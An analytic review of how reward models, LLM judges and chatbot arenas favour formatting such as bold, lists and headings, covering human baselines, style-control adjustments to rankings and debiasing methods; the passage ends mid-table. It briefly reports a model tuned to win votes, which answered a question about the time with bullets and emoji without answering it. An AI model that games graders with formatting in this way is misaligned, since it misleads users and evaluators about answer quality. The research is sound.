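Bharadwaj and colleagues used both measures to test four reward models and three LLM judges. To test structure, length and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. To test vagueness, they used questions about language technology, and to test sycophancy, they used questions that express an opinion.

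Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, and paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged those for every other feature. They could choose a tie and had to explain their choice. The table shows the average for the four reward models on three of the features.

| Feature | Reward models preferred more of it | People preferred more of it |
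|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

A skew rate can't show that a grader values a feature too much without a baseline, such as people's choices. Structure had by far the highest skew rate of the three features, but it was the one on which reward models and people agreed. The reward models chose the version with more jargon more than twice as often as people did, even though they chose it less than half the time, which on its own would suggest a slight bias against jargon.

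Structure also had the lowest miscalibration rate of the five features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report the rate as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges' judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

This is good evidence that the reward models didn't choose structured answers too often on these questions. It is much weaker evidence that they chose them in the right cases. If people prefer the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a grader that always chooses it will disagree with them on only 10.5%, which is less than the reward models did. A grader that chooses it at random 89.5% of the time will disagree on about 19%. The reward models' disagreement rate lies between the two, so it could come mostly from a blanket preference for structure. Testing whether a grader can identify unsuitable structure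 requires more pairs in which people prefer the plain version.

The formula's handling of ties also affects the comparison. It counts a pair as favouring the feature only if most people preferred the version with more of it, so a majority for a tie counts the same as a majority against. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so some of the gap for length may come from pairs that people considered equal. Ties can't explain the result for structure, because they could only have lowered the human rate.

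For the structure pairs, the second rewrite should have removed the structure, but the printed instruction tells GPT-4o to remove text meant to please the user and is identical to the instruction for sycophancy. This is probably a copying error in the paper, since people are unlikely to have had such a strong preference if both versions were equally structured. If GPT-4o did receive this instruction, it's unclear what the pairs compared.

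### A preference that people barely share

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, each in plain prose and in Markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold. Five LLM judges compared the two versions of each answer in both orders. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for Markdown, so a score of +1 means the judge always chose Markdown and 0 means it had no overall preference.

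Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o only +0.10. Soumik and a volunteer each chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs, to find out whether readers share this preference.

| | Chose Markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
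| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |
| The two people | 57% | 43% |

Llama and GPT-4o called the remaining pairs ties.

Soumik concludes that the four judges with strong preferences are biased, because people don't share those preferences. How safe that conclusion is depends on how precisely 30 pairs can measure what people prefer. The two people gave 60 verdicts, 34 of them for Markdown. The usual 95% margin of error is

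1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 60) ≈ 0.13,

which gives a range of about 44% to 70%. This treats all 60 verdicts as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs. If the second person's verdicts added no information, the margin would be 18 points and the range about 39% to 74%. The narrower range is probably closer to the truth, since the two people agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs. But neither range allows for the choice of people. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and two people, one of them the study's author, can't show how much readers in general vary.

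The judges' figures are uncertain too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29 choices out of 30 give a plausible range of 83% to 99% for its true rate, using the Wilson formula, which suits small samples. That is well above either range for people. Llama's 22 out of 30 give a range of 56% to 86%, which overlaps both ranges for people.

Llama's figure is also misleading because Llama rated seven pairs as ties, while the two people rated none that way. Llama chose Markdown in 22 of the other 23 pairs. GPT-4o chose Markdown in 16 of the 28 pairs it didn't rate as ties, or 57%, the same percentage as the two people.

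### Why the two studies disagree

The graders in the two studies behaved alike, but people's choices differed greatly between the studies. If there were no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means it chose Markdown 88% of the time, close to the reward models' 89.5% for structure.

Part of that difference arises because Bharadwaj and colleagues report the majority preference among three people, which tends to be more lopsided than individual preferences. If each person independently chooses the structured version with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability 3p² − 2p³. A p of 80% gives a majority rate of about 90%. Soumik's 57% should therefore probably be compared with a figure nearer 80% than 90%, which still leaves a wide gap.

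The instructions may explain some of the rest. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" and to justify their choices in detail. When two answers have the same content, a participant who has to justify the choice in writing may well pick the one with visible structure, because structure is easy to point to. Soumik's instruction to choose the version they would rather read and use is closer to what a chatbot user wants.

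The questions differed as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only single sentences that ended in a question mark, which excludes most requests to write a letter or a story. A fifth of Soumik's questions were creative writing, where the judges' preference for Markdown nearly disappeared:

| Judge | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
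| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts, but the pattern is hard to explain if the judges reward Markdown everywhere. Soumik suggests that they may be responding to a real readability advantage in technical answers. This is in tension with the study's main conclusion that the preference is bias. Both could be true if the judges favour Markdown where it helps but give it too much weight.

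Finally, the two studies looked at different formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their feature mainly as lists, while Soumik's versions could combine headings, bullets and bold. People might like a list but find all three together excessive.

For short factual questions, the larger study is the better guide to what people choose, though its instructions probably raised the figure. Soumik's study gives reason to doubt that the result holds for other questions or heavier formatting, but it is too small to show how far people's preferences fall.

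### How much a grader will give up for formatting

Skew and miscalibration rates record which version a grader prefers but not by how much. A reward model that scores every list 0.1 points higher than the matching prose has a skew rate of 100%, as does one that scores every list 3 points higher. The first will prefer the prose once its content is slightly better, while the second may prefer a list even when it contains a serious mistake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test formatting against something else that matters, such as accuracy.

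Zhou and colleagues tested graders on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They made the worse answer more attractive and the better one plainer, then measured the share of each grader's correct verdicts that this reversed. The share was 12.2% for Kimi K2, 13.7% for o4-mini and 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it ranged from 20.4% to 50.2% for seven reward models.

One of those reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was also among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Attractive formatting reversed 46.8% of its correct judgments. So a group of reward models can choose structured answers about as often as people do, yet include a model that lets formatting outweigh differences in quality that people noticed.

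Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because the formatting could have made a slightly worse answer the more useful one. Zhou and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping only pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human ranking after the change. This filter kept 304 of 500 pairs, but it relies on a judge that strongly favours Markdown in Soumik's test.

Graders also change some verdicts when the same comparison is simply repeated. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) correct for this by sending each original comparison twice. If 12% of verdicts change after an alteration and 4% change on repetition alone, they attribute only the remaining 8% to the alteration. They applied this to nine other biases in graders from 2024 and 2026, and the same correction would improve tests of formatting.

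The studies by Bharadwaj, Soumik and Zhou and their colleagues used graders from 2025 or earlier. Newer tests mostly set formatting against correctness. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave graders 500 pairs of mathematics answers in which the wrong answer had typeset equations and step headings and the right one was plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. Some of the errors may be ordinary mathematical mistakes. Formatting therefore seldom overrides correctness for these graders, at least when they can check the answer. The result is little evidence about how they grade essays or advice, where quality is harder to check and a small preference for formatting could decide more comparisons.

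RM-Bench, another test of this kind, has a right and a wrong answer to each question. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy on these pairs. Fourteen decision models, which return probabilities instead of writing a verdict, lost between 12.9 and 33.1 points.

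Some small models do much worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a family of them called Laya chose the right answer in only 34% to 41% of the hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 59% to 62% of the time when the right answer was the more elaborate one, so they evidently followed style more than content.

These losses can't all be due to formatting, because only one of the three kinds of hard pair isolates it. That kind compares a detailed right answer in plain text with a detailed wrong answer in Markdown. In the other two, the wrong answer is also longer. A developer who cares about formatting should look at the results for the first kind separately.

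A test that pairs a well-formatted wrong answer with a plainly formatted correct one is easier to interpret than a test that pairs two answers with the same content. If the grade is supposed to measure correctness, preferring the wrong answer is a mistake, however much the formatting helps readers. When the content is the same, the researcher first has to decide whether either answer deserves a higher grade.

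### Does equal content deserve a tie?

Soumik scores the judges on the assumption that a fair judge would call every matched pair a tie. Zhou and colleagues similarly class formatting as irrelevant to the task. The assumption is appealing because it requires no human judgements, but it holds only if formatting is worth nothing to the reader, which is implausible for something like the laptop table. The same objection applies to the 50–50 split that Zhang and colleagues expect of an unbiased reward model.

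If two versions of an answer differ only in formatting, a grader should rate them as tied when the grading criterion excludes formatting by definition. *The Test Oracle Problem*, for example, asked judges which of two versions was more faithful to the facts. Putting a bullet in front of a sentence doesn't make it more faithful, so any consistent preference for one version is an error.

Researchers can also test whether a tie is the right verdict. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), human raters compared original answers with altered ones on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equivalent. The researchers tested whether the average rating was within 0.30 of 3, and it was for alterations such as extra wordiness. A judge that marked those answers down was therefore reacting to something people didn't consider a difference in quality. Running the same test on formatting would be clearly better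 than assuming a tie, though the average could hide benefits on some questions that cancel out harms on others.

For the same reason, a skew rate of 50% doesn't show that a grader is neutral. A grader that chooses lists for recipes and prose for letters can have that skew rate, and so can one that chooses at random.

### Three baselines

A grader's preference for formatting can be compared with an even split, with what people choose, or with what measurably helps readers. For example, a grader might choose the formatted version in 90 of 100 matched pairs, while people choose it in 80 and readers do better with it in 60.

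| Baseline | Expected choices of the formatted version | Grader's excess |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | 50 | 40 |
| What people choose | 80 | 10 |
| What helps readers | 60 | 30 |

The grader is the same in each row, so two researchers could report an excess of 10 and 40 points without disagreeing about any measurement. (A tie means an expected 50 choices only if the grader has to pick one version every time.)

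The natural baseline for a grader meant to predict people's votes is what people choose, which lets formatting count without anyone having to say why it matters. But there is no single human rate to compare with, because how often people choose the more formatted answer depends on the people, the instructions and the pairs of answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that, in votes from a French arena, one standard deviation more bold went with 19% higher odds of winning. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%, far below the 80% or 90% in matched pairs, where the answers differ in little else. A fair comparison therefore needs people and graders to judge the same pairs.

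Selecting pairs by what people chose can also mislead. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 real arena pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A grader that fails this test probably overvalues elaborate answers, but one that passes may simply penalize them, because choosing the shorter answer every time would earn a perfect score. A balanced test would add pairs in which people preferred the elaborate answer.

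People may also prefer formatting that misleads them. In the highlighting experiment, readers who saw highlights accepted more wrong answers. If they also liked the highlights, a grader that matched their choices would look perfectly calibrated. To avoid this problem, a researcher could give the two versions of each answer to different readers and set them a task, such as finding a price or spotting an error. In the miscalibration formula, the researcher would then replace hᵢ with whether readers did better with the formatted version.

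Measuring readers' accuracy with each version is the right baseline for a grader that is supposed to reward usefulness, but it takes many readers. To detect reliably that one version raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, a researcher needs roughly 290 readers for each version. Testing 100 pairs would therefore take about 58,000 readings, compared with the 300 judgements for structure in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Pooling similar questions would reduce that number. A few hundred readers could show whether tables help people compare products. The researcher could then check whether the grader scores tables higher for such questions, and whether it still does when the table contains a mistake.

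## Whether rankings should remove the effect of formatting

Models that format heavily can rise in an arena's ranking because voters like formatting. Some arenas therefore estimate how much formatting affects votes on average and subtract that effect from the models' ratings, an adjustment called style control. This improves the ranking if formatting wins votes without helping readers, but makes it worse if voters prefer formatting because it helps them.

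### How the adjustment works

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, model A's chance of beating model B depends only on the gap between their ratings. Style control adds a term for the difference between the two answers that the voter saw:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + γz)))

Here d is A's rating minus B's, z is how much more formatting A's answer has, and γ is how much one unit of extra formatting helps an answer win. The regression estimates γ and all the ratings together. If there are several features, such as length, headings and bold, each gets its own z and γ. The adjusted ranking uses only the ratings, which predict how often each model would win if the answers had equal formatting.

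Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles.

| | Battles | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's answer has a list | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Neither answer has a list | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All battles | 1,000 | 580 (58%) |

An ordinary ranking uses the last row and puts A about 56 points ahead, on the usual scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. But A wins only half the battles where neither answer has a list, so style control sets d to 0 and ranks the two models equally. It attributes A's whole lead to lists, with γ = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

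The calculation gives the same result whether or not the lists help anyone. If they do help, the adjustment removes a lead that A deserved. A might also use lists whenever its answers have more content, and voters may have liked the content rather than the lists. In that case, γ includes the value of the extra content.

The result also relies on the 200 battles without lists. If A always used a list and B never did, we couldn't tell from the votes how much of the difference came from the lists and how much from everything else A does. A real arena avoids this problem by estimating γ from many models' battles, which assumes that a list has the same effect whichever model writes it and whatever the question.

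### From an experiment to the default

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control on 28 August 2024 to adjust its rankings for the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang begin *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by asking why GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. For each feature, they divided the difference between two answers by the total for both, because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but double the length of a 20-token answer.

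Style control resolved both puzzles as expected. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In 2024, the adjustment corrected mostly for length, which mattered much more than formatting. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that the arena published at the time: 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. An increase of one standard deviation in length therefore went with about 28% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in lists with about 3%.

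Li and colleagues call these features confounders, but admit that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A confounder is normally an outside factor that affects both things a researcher is comparing, as the hospital did in the chest X-ray example. Formatting isn't an outside factor, because the model produces it as part of its answer, for example when it wins votes by setting out a comparison as a table.

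Arena has since corrected for some factors outside the answer itself, such as its position on the screen. In 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These voters favoured the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), so Arena added a term for this to the same regression. Nobody is likely to object, because an answer's position can't make it better. The term for bold works the same way mathematically, even though bold can improve an answer.

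Arena has applied style control to its ranking by default since May 2025, Huang and colleagues report. It publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary ratings the default for search again, after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

Small adjustments can change the order at the top of the ranking, where scores are close. On 22 November 2026, the top 15 of 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 34 points of one another (Arena, 2026). A model with a 34-point lead over another beats it about 55% of the time.

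### What Scale's ranking also removes

The data-labelling company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a rival to LMArena's ranking, in September 2025. Its voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes adjustments for each answer's length, number of formatting elements and loading time. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* still refers to that report.

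The formatting adjustment moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth place to fifth. The interfaces that Scale used for o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently return formatted text, and Scale showed voters the raw output instead of prompting the models for formatting. This is a good case for adjustment, because some of o3's lack of formatting came from the test set-up and might not occur when people use the model elsewhere.

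The adjustment for loading time is harder to justify. People voted more often for answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the link. For example, models that reason at length before answering are slower, and on hard questions the reasoning can make their answers better. Adjusting for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. This may have removed credit for better answers, even though waiting has no value in itself. Adjusting for bold could also remove credit for better answers, even if bold did nothing for readers.

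### How formatting goes with votes in a French arena

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, explain that voters need no account and are not paid, and that the arena is used a lot in schools and universities, so its voters differ from the technology enthusiasts who might seek out an arena. *What Wins a Vote?*, whose authors include a member of the Compar:IA team, analyses 137,113 of the arena's French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties.

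The analysis estimates each model's rating and the weights for formatting together. This prevents bold from getting credit merely because good models use a lot of it. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. The first column comes from analyzing each feature alone, the second from analyzing all five kinds of formatting together, and the third from adding length and several measures of language.

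| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The figures for bold, headings and lists shrink because these features tend to occur together in longer answers. When a feature is considered alone, its figure also reflects the features that come with it. When all of them are in the regression, that shared effect is divided among them. The last column also uses a slightly smaller set of votes, but bold's figure on that set was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language. So none of the columns shows the effect of adding bold to an otherwise unchanged answer.

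Lists end up with no statistically significant link to winning, although Zhang and colleagues had found them in more of the winning answers in Chatbot Arena. Bold keeps about half its advantage. A measure of vocabulary variety has a stronger link to winning than any kind of formatting, at 16.8%.

Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.985 between the old and new ratings. Some models still moved a long way. Mistral-large-2512, which formats heavily, fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

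### Less credit for bold in longer conversations

Compar:IA visitors can ask follow-up questions before they vote. In conversations with one question, a standard deviation more bold went with 30.1% higher odds of winning, but in longer conversations it went with only 7.4%. With length and language in the regression, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. (These analyses limited the influence of extreme differences between answers, so the first pair isn't directly comparable with the 19.0% for all conversations.)

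*What Wins a Vote?* offers a signalling explanation. Bold and headings show how an answer is organised, which may matter most when a voter has little else to judge by. After several questions, the voter has also seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The learning experiments don't predict this, and the paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

There are other possible explanations. Visitors choose whether to continue, so those who do may have harder questions or read more carefully from the start. The study also counts bold phrases over the whole conversation, which may contribute because ten extra phrases make less difference to four answers than to one. But it counts length the same way, and the figure for length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

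Even if the hypothesis is right, bold could be helping voters find the main points or making them think a careful model wrote the answer. As a sign of care, bold would matter less once voters had seen more of the model's work, but it might stay more useful for finding the main points because a long conversation gives voters more text to search. The drop therefore fits slightly better with the idea that voters treat bold as a sign of care, but it is weak evidence because the two groups of voters chose their own conversations.

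### Different tasks, different formatting

The researchers also sorted the opening questions by task, using simple keyword rules. These results are exploratory because nobody had checked the rules against this set of votes, and about a third of the questions fitted no category.

| Task | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9%\* | −1.5% |
| Summarising | +34.7%\* | −4.5% |
| Code | +28.1%\* | +13.1%\* |
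| Explanation | +26.7%\* | −1.0% |
| Ideas | +19.1%\* | +6.4% |
| Mathematics | +16.3% | +10.3% |
| Writing | +15.1%\* | −6.1%\* |
| List or table | +7.8% | +16.8%\* |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2%\* |

An asterisk marks a figure whose 95% interval excludes zero. The full analysis has 45 figures, one for each of five kinds of formatting in each of nine tasks, so chance alone should produce two or three asterisks. There are 17, which suggests that some of these links are real but doesn't show which ones.

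Bold is linked to more wins in every task except translation, where the interval includes zero, so these votes don't establish that bold hurts translations. Code blocks are a clearer example of formatting that suits some tasks and not others. They are linked to more wins when people ask for code and fewer when people ask for a piece of writing, so their overall figure, which is close to zero, doesn't mean that voters don't care about them.

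Style control normally applies one weight per feature to every question. A weight near zero for code blocks would leave both effects in the ranking. A positive weight for bold would take credit away from a translation that uses bold, even though the bold may already have been losing it votes.

The weights also vary between arenas. Huang and colleagues had visitors compare chatbots trained by AI agents in two rounds, a few days apart. One standard deviation more bold text went with about 25% higher odds of winning in the first round, but bold text had no detectable link to winning in the second. Each round had only about 1,000 usable votes, so chance could explain much of the difference. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (now Arena), used far more votes and found that the weights in its arena stayed fairly stable over time.

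### Are adjusted rankings better at measuring ability?

If votes for formatting are mostly mistakes, removing their effect might bring a ranking closer to the results of tests that don't depend on voters. *What Wins a Vote?* tested this with seven capability benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how closely the order of the models correlated with their order in the raw Compar:IA ranking and in the ranking adjusted for formatting. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.

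| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw | Adjusted for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
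| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 |

The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less than the unadjusted one with all seven benchmarks. None of the differences is statistically established, though the interval for FrontierMath ends exactly at zero. The seven comparisons aren't independent, since they all use the same two rankings and draw on the same pool of models. Their pointing the same way is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for independent comparisons, which would all agree by chance only about once in 64 times.

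A clear difference wouldn't have settled the matter either, because benchmarks such as science tests don't measure how easy an answer is to read. Suppose capable models use more bold, but bold does nothing for readers. The raw ranking would agree better with the benchmarks because bold is a sign of capability, even though voters would be wrong to reward it. Or suppose bold does help readers, but weak models use as much of it as strong ones. The adjusted ranking would then agree better with the benchmarks, even though the adjustment would ignore that benefit.

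The models that moved most are also missing from the broadest comparison. On Compar:IA's live site on 27 July 2026, turning on style control, which adjusts for both length and formatting, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but neither model was among the 38 that the researchers could match to the Epoch index. Some of the adjusted rankings were still surprising. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed in 4th place, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

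Li and colleagues had started from a similar sense that some models ranked too high or too low. Such expectations are a reason to investigate a ranking, but they come partly from other rankings and tests. An adjustment that produces the expected ranking could still remove the wrong thing.

### An experiment that could settle more

*What Wins a Vote?* proposes that arenas randomly change the formatting of answers without changing their content. In each battle, for example, the arena could display one of the two answers, chosen at random, without formatting. If formatting has no effect on votes, the plain answers will win half the time. If they win only 46%, about 1,200 votes would usually be enough to detect the difference. Arena's text ranking had more than 9.2 million votes by November 2026.

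If the plain answers won just as often, formatting wouldn't be winning votes. Formatted answers would be winning because of something else about them, such as better-organised content, and style control would have been removing credit for that. If the plain answers won less often, formatting would be winning votes, as it did in the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. That result still wouldn't show whether voters were right to care about formatting.

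To find out, researchers would also have to test how well people use the formatted and plain answers. If people did better with formatting and caught just as many errors, an arena meant to rank models by usefulness should keep the votes that models gained through formatting. If people did no better, or missed more errors, the case for removing those votes would be much stronger.

Running the experiment on both single questions and longer conversations would also test the signalling hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, an answer will lose more votes from having its formatting removed when the voter has seen only one answer from each model.

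Li and colleagues were planning randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024, and *What Wins a Vote?* still called for one in September 2026.

### Votes won by looks

Surge AI strongly criticizes arena voting, arguing that visitors skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold, bullet points and emoji, even when the answer is wrong. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

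Surge sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting free public votes. Arena has the opposite interest, since it supports itself by selling evaluations to companies and AI labs.

Surge disagreed with 52% of the votes, and it would have disagreed with about half if voters had picked winners by tossing a coin. The figure therefore implies that the votes are unrelated to quality as Surge judges it. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of about 0.7 between Compar:IA's raw ranking and the Epoch index, although Compar:IA is a different arena. The cake pan example shows that a wrong answer can win, but it doesn't show that formatting was the reason, and Surge attributes the vote to the answer looking more confident.

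The evidence that developers tune models to win votes is better. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena. The arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). According to Surge, when someone asked the model the time, it replied with bullet points, bold phrases and emoji but never answered the question. When the arena extended style control to cover emoji and emotional tone, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

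Style control reduces the benefit of adding formatting to win votes. If bold text wins votes at the usual rate, a developer who adds more of it gains nothing in the adjusted ranking. But style control adjusts only for the features that the arena measures, so a developer could switch from bold to tables, or from emoji to a warmer tone.

Style control also doesn't distinguish good votes from bad ones. If the answer about the cake pan had more formatting than its rival, its model would get less credit for winning under style control, but it would still get some. This supports Surge's complaint that no correction can make careless votes careful. Surge concludes that the arena should be abandoned, but the same facts could also justify keeping it as a measure of what people like.

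Adjustment can also be justified even if voters are right to reward formatting, because formatting is much easier to change than reasoning or knowledge. A company that wants plain paragraphs can often get them by adding one sentence to its instructions, so it may care little about a model's default formatting when choosing one. An adjusted ranking suits this company better, even if most arena visitors benefit from the formatting.

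### What the adjustment can take away

The simplest objection to removing the effect of formatting is that choosing good formatting is a skill. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that formatting inflates ratings or that better models organise their answers better. The adjustment lowers the ratings of models that format heavily in either case. The correlation between how much a model formatted and how its rating changed was −0.98, which confirms that the adjustment followed its formula but doesn't show that the lost points were undeserved.

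Under style control, a model still keeps some credit for formatting well. The method removes the average effect of a given amount of formatting, so two models that use the same amount lose about the same number of points. If one model uses lists in recipes and the other uses them in condolence letters, the first will keep the lead this gives it.

But the adjustment can give developers a reason to format too little. Suppose a list adds 0.4 on average to the exponent in the formula. The table shows what happens if a model uses a list where its rival writes prose.

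| Question | Added by voters | Taken away by the adjustment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | +0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| A comparison of laptops | +0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| A condolence letter | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

A developer trying to do well in the raw ranking would use lists for both the recipe and the laptops. In the adjusted ranking, the same developer would drop the list of laptops, even though voters prefer it, because it wins fewer votes than the average list. The raw ranking gives the better incentive here if votes reflect what helps readers, but the adjusted ranking gives the better incentive if voters overvalue every list by 0.4.

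It is also unclear how many features a ranking should adjust for, since adjusting for everything measurable about an answer would leave little to rate. Arenas have adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold, emoji, tone and loading time, and the Compar:IA researchers also tried adjusting for varied vocabulary and long sentences. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect precise, specialised words, which are closer to content than to style. The ranking with every adjustment agreed less with six of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did, though again no difference was clear.

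### Publishing both rankings

*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Publishing both shows how much a model's rank depends on the features adjusted for, without implying that either rank is the true one. The paper also recommends choosing those features in advance, so that no one can try different sets until a favourite model ranks first. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, fell by 19 places when the researchers adjusted for formatting and by 48 when they added length and language.

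Huang and colleagues report ratings with and without style control, and their results show why one isn't enough. In their first round, NVIDIA's chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 to 1,161, but with style control the two were level, at 1,094 and 1,095. They were nearly level again in the second round, at 1,054 and 1,061. The researchers then ran extra battles between the leading models. Visitors chose NVIDIA's chatbot in 39 of its 65 battles against the agent-trained one and chose the agent-trained one in 18. The other eight had no winner.

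This doesn't show that the adjusted ratings were wrong, because they estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, and these answers didn't. Someone who wants to know which chatbot people will prefer with its default length and formatting should use the raw rating. Someone who plans to control both has more reason to use the adjusted rating, though the adjustment may also have removed credit for content.

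An arena that publishes both adjusted and unadjusted rankings still has to choose which one visitors see first. Compar:IA, like Arena, shows the adjusted ranking by default. In July 2026, a visitor who looked only at that ranking would have seen GPT-5.3 in first place, but not that 46 models ranked above it before the adjustment.

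## Correcting a grader without removing what readers value

An arena can adjust for formatting after people have voted, but a developer training a chatbot has to correct the grader before training because the chatbot learns from the grader's scores. Researchers have proposed many corrections, and each requires deciding how much preference for formatting to keep. It is easy to over-correct by removing more of that preference than readers' own judgement or benefit warrants.

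### Removing the preference altogether

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats formatting as unrelated to quality. Its ideal reward model would choose the version of an answer with bold text half the time.

Their method, DIR, gives the reward model an opponent during training. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. A small second network looks at the difference between two answers' numbers and guesses which answer has the formatting. The reward model has to predict people's choices while keeping those guesses close to chance. In symbols, training tries to maximise

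I(choice; question and answers) − λ × I(choice; formatting),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and λ sets how much the second term matters. If the bold answer is equally likely to come first or second, a grader that picks it 89% of the time reveals about half a bit of information about which answer was bold, out of a possible one bit. At 51.2%, it reveals less than a thousandth of a bit.

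The researchers measured those rates before and after correcting the preference, which they had deliberately introduced with falsely labelled pairs, as Zhang and colleagues had done.

| Training method | Chose bold | Chose the list |
|---|---|---|
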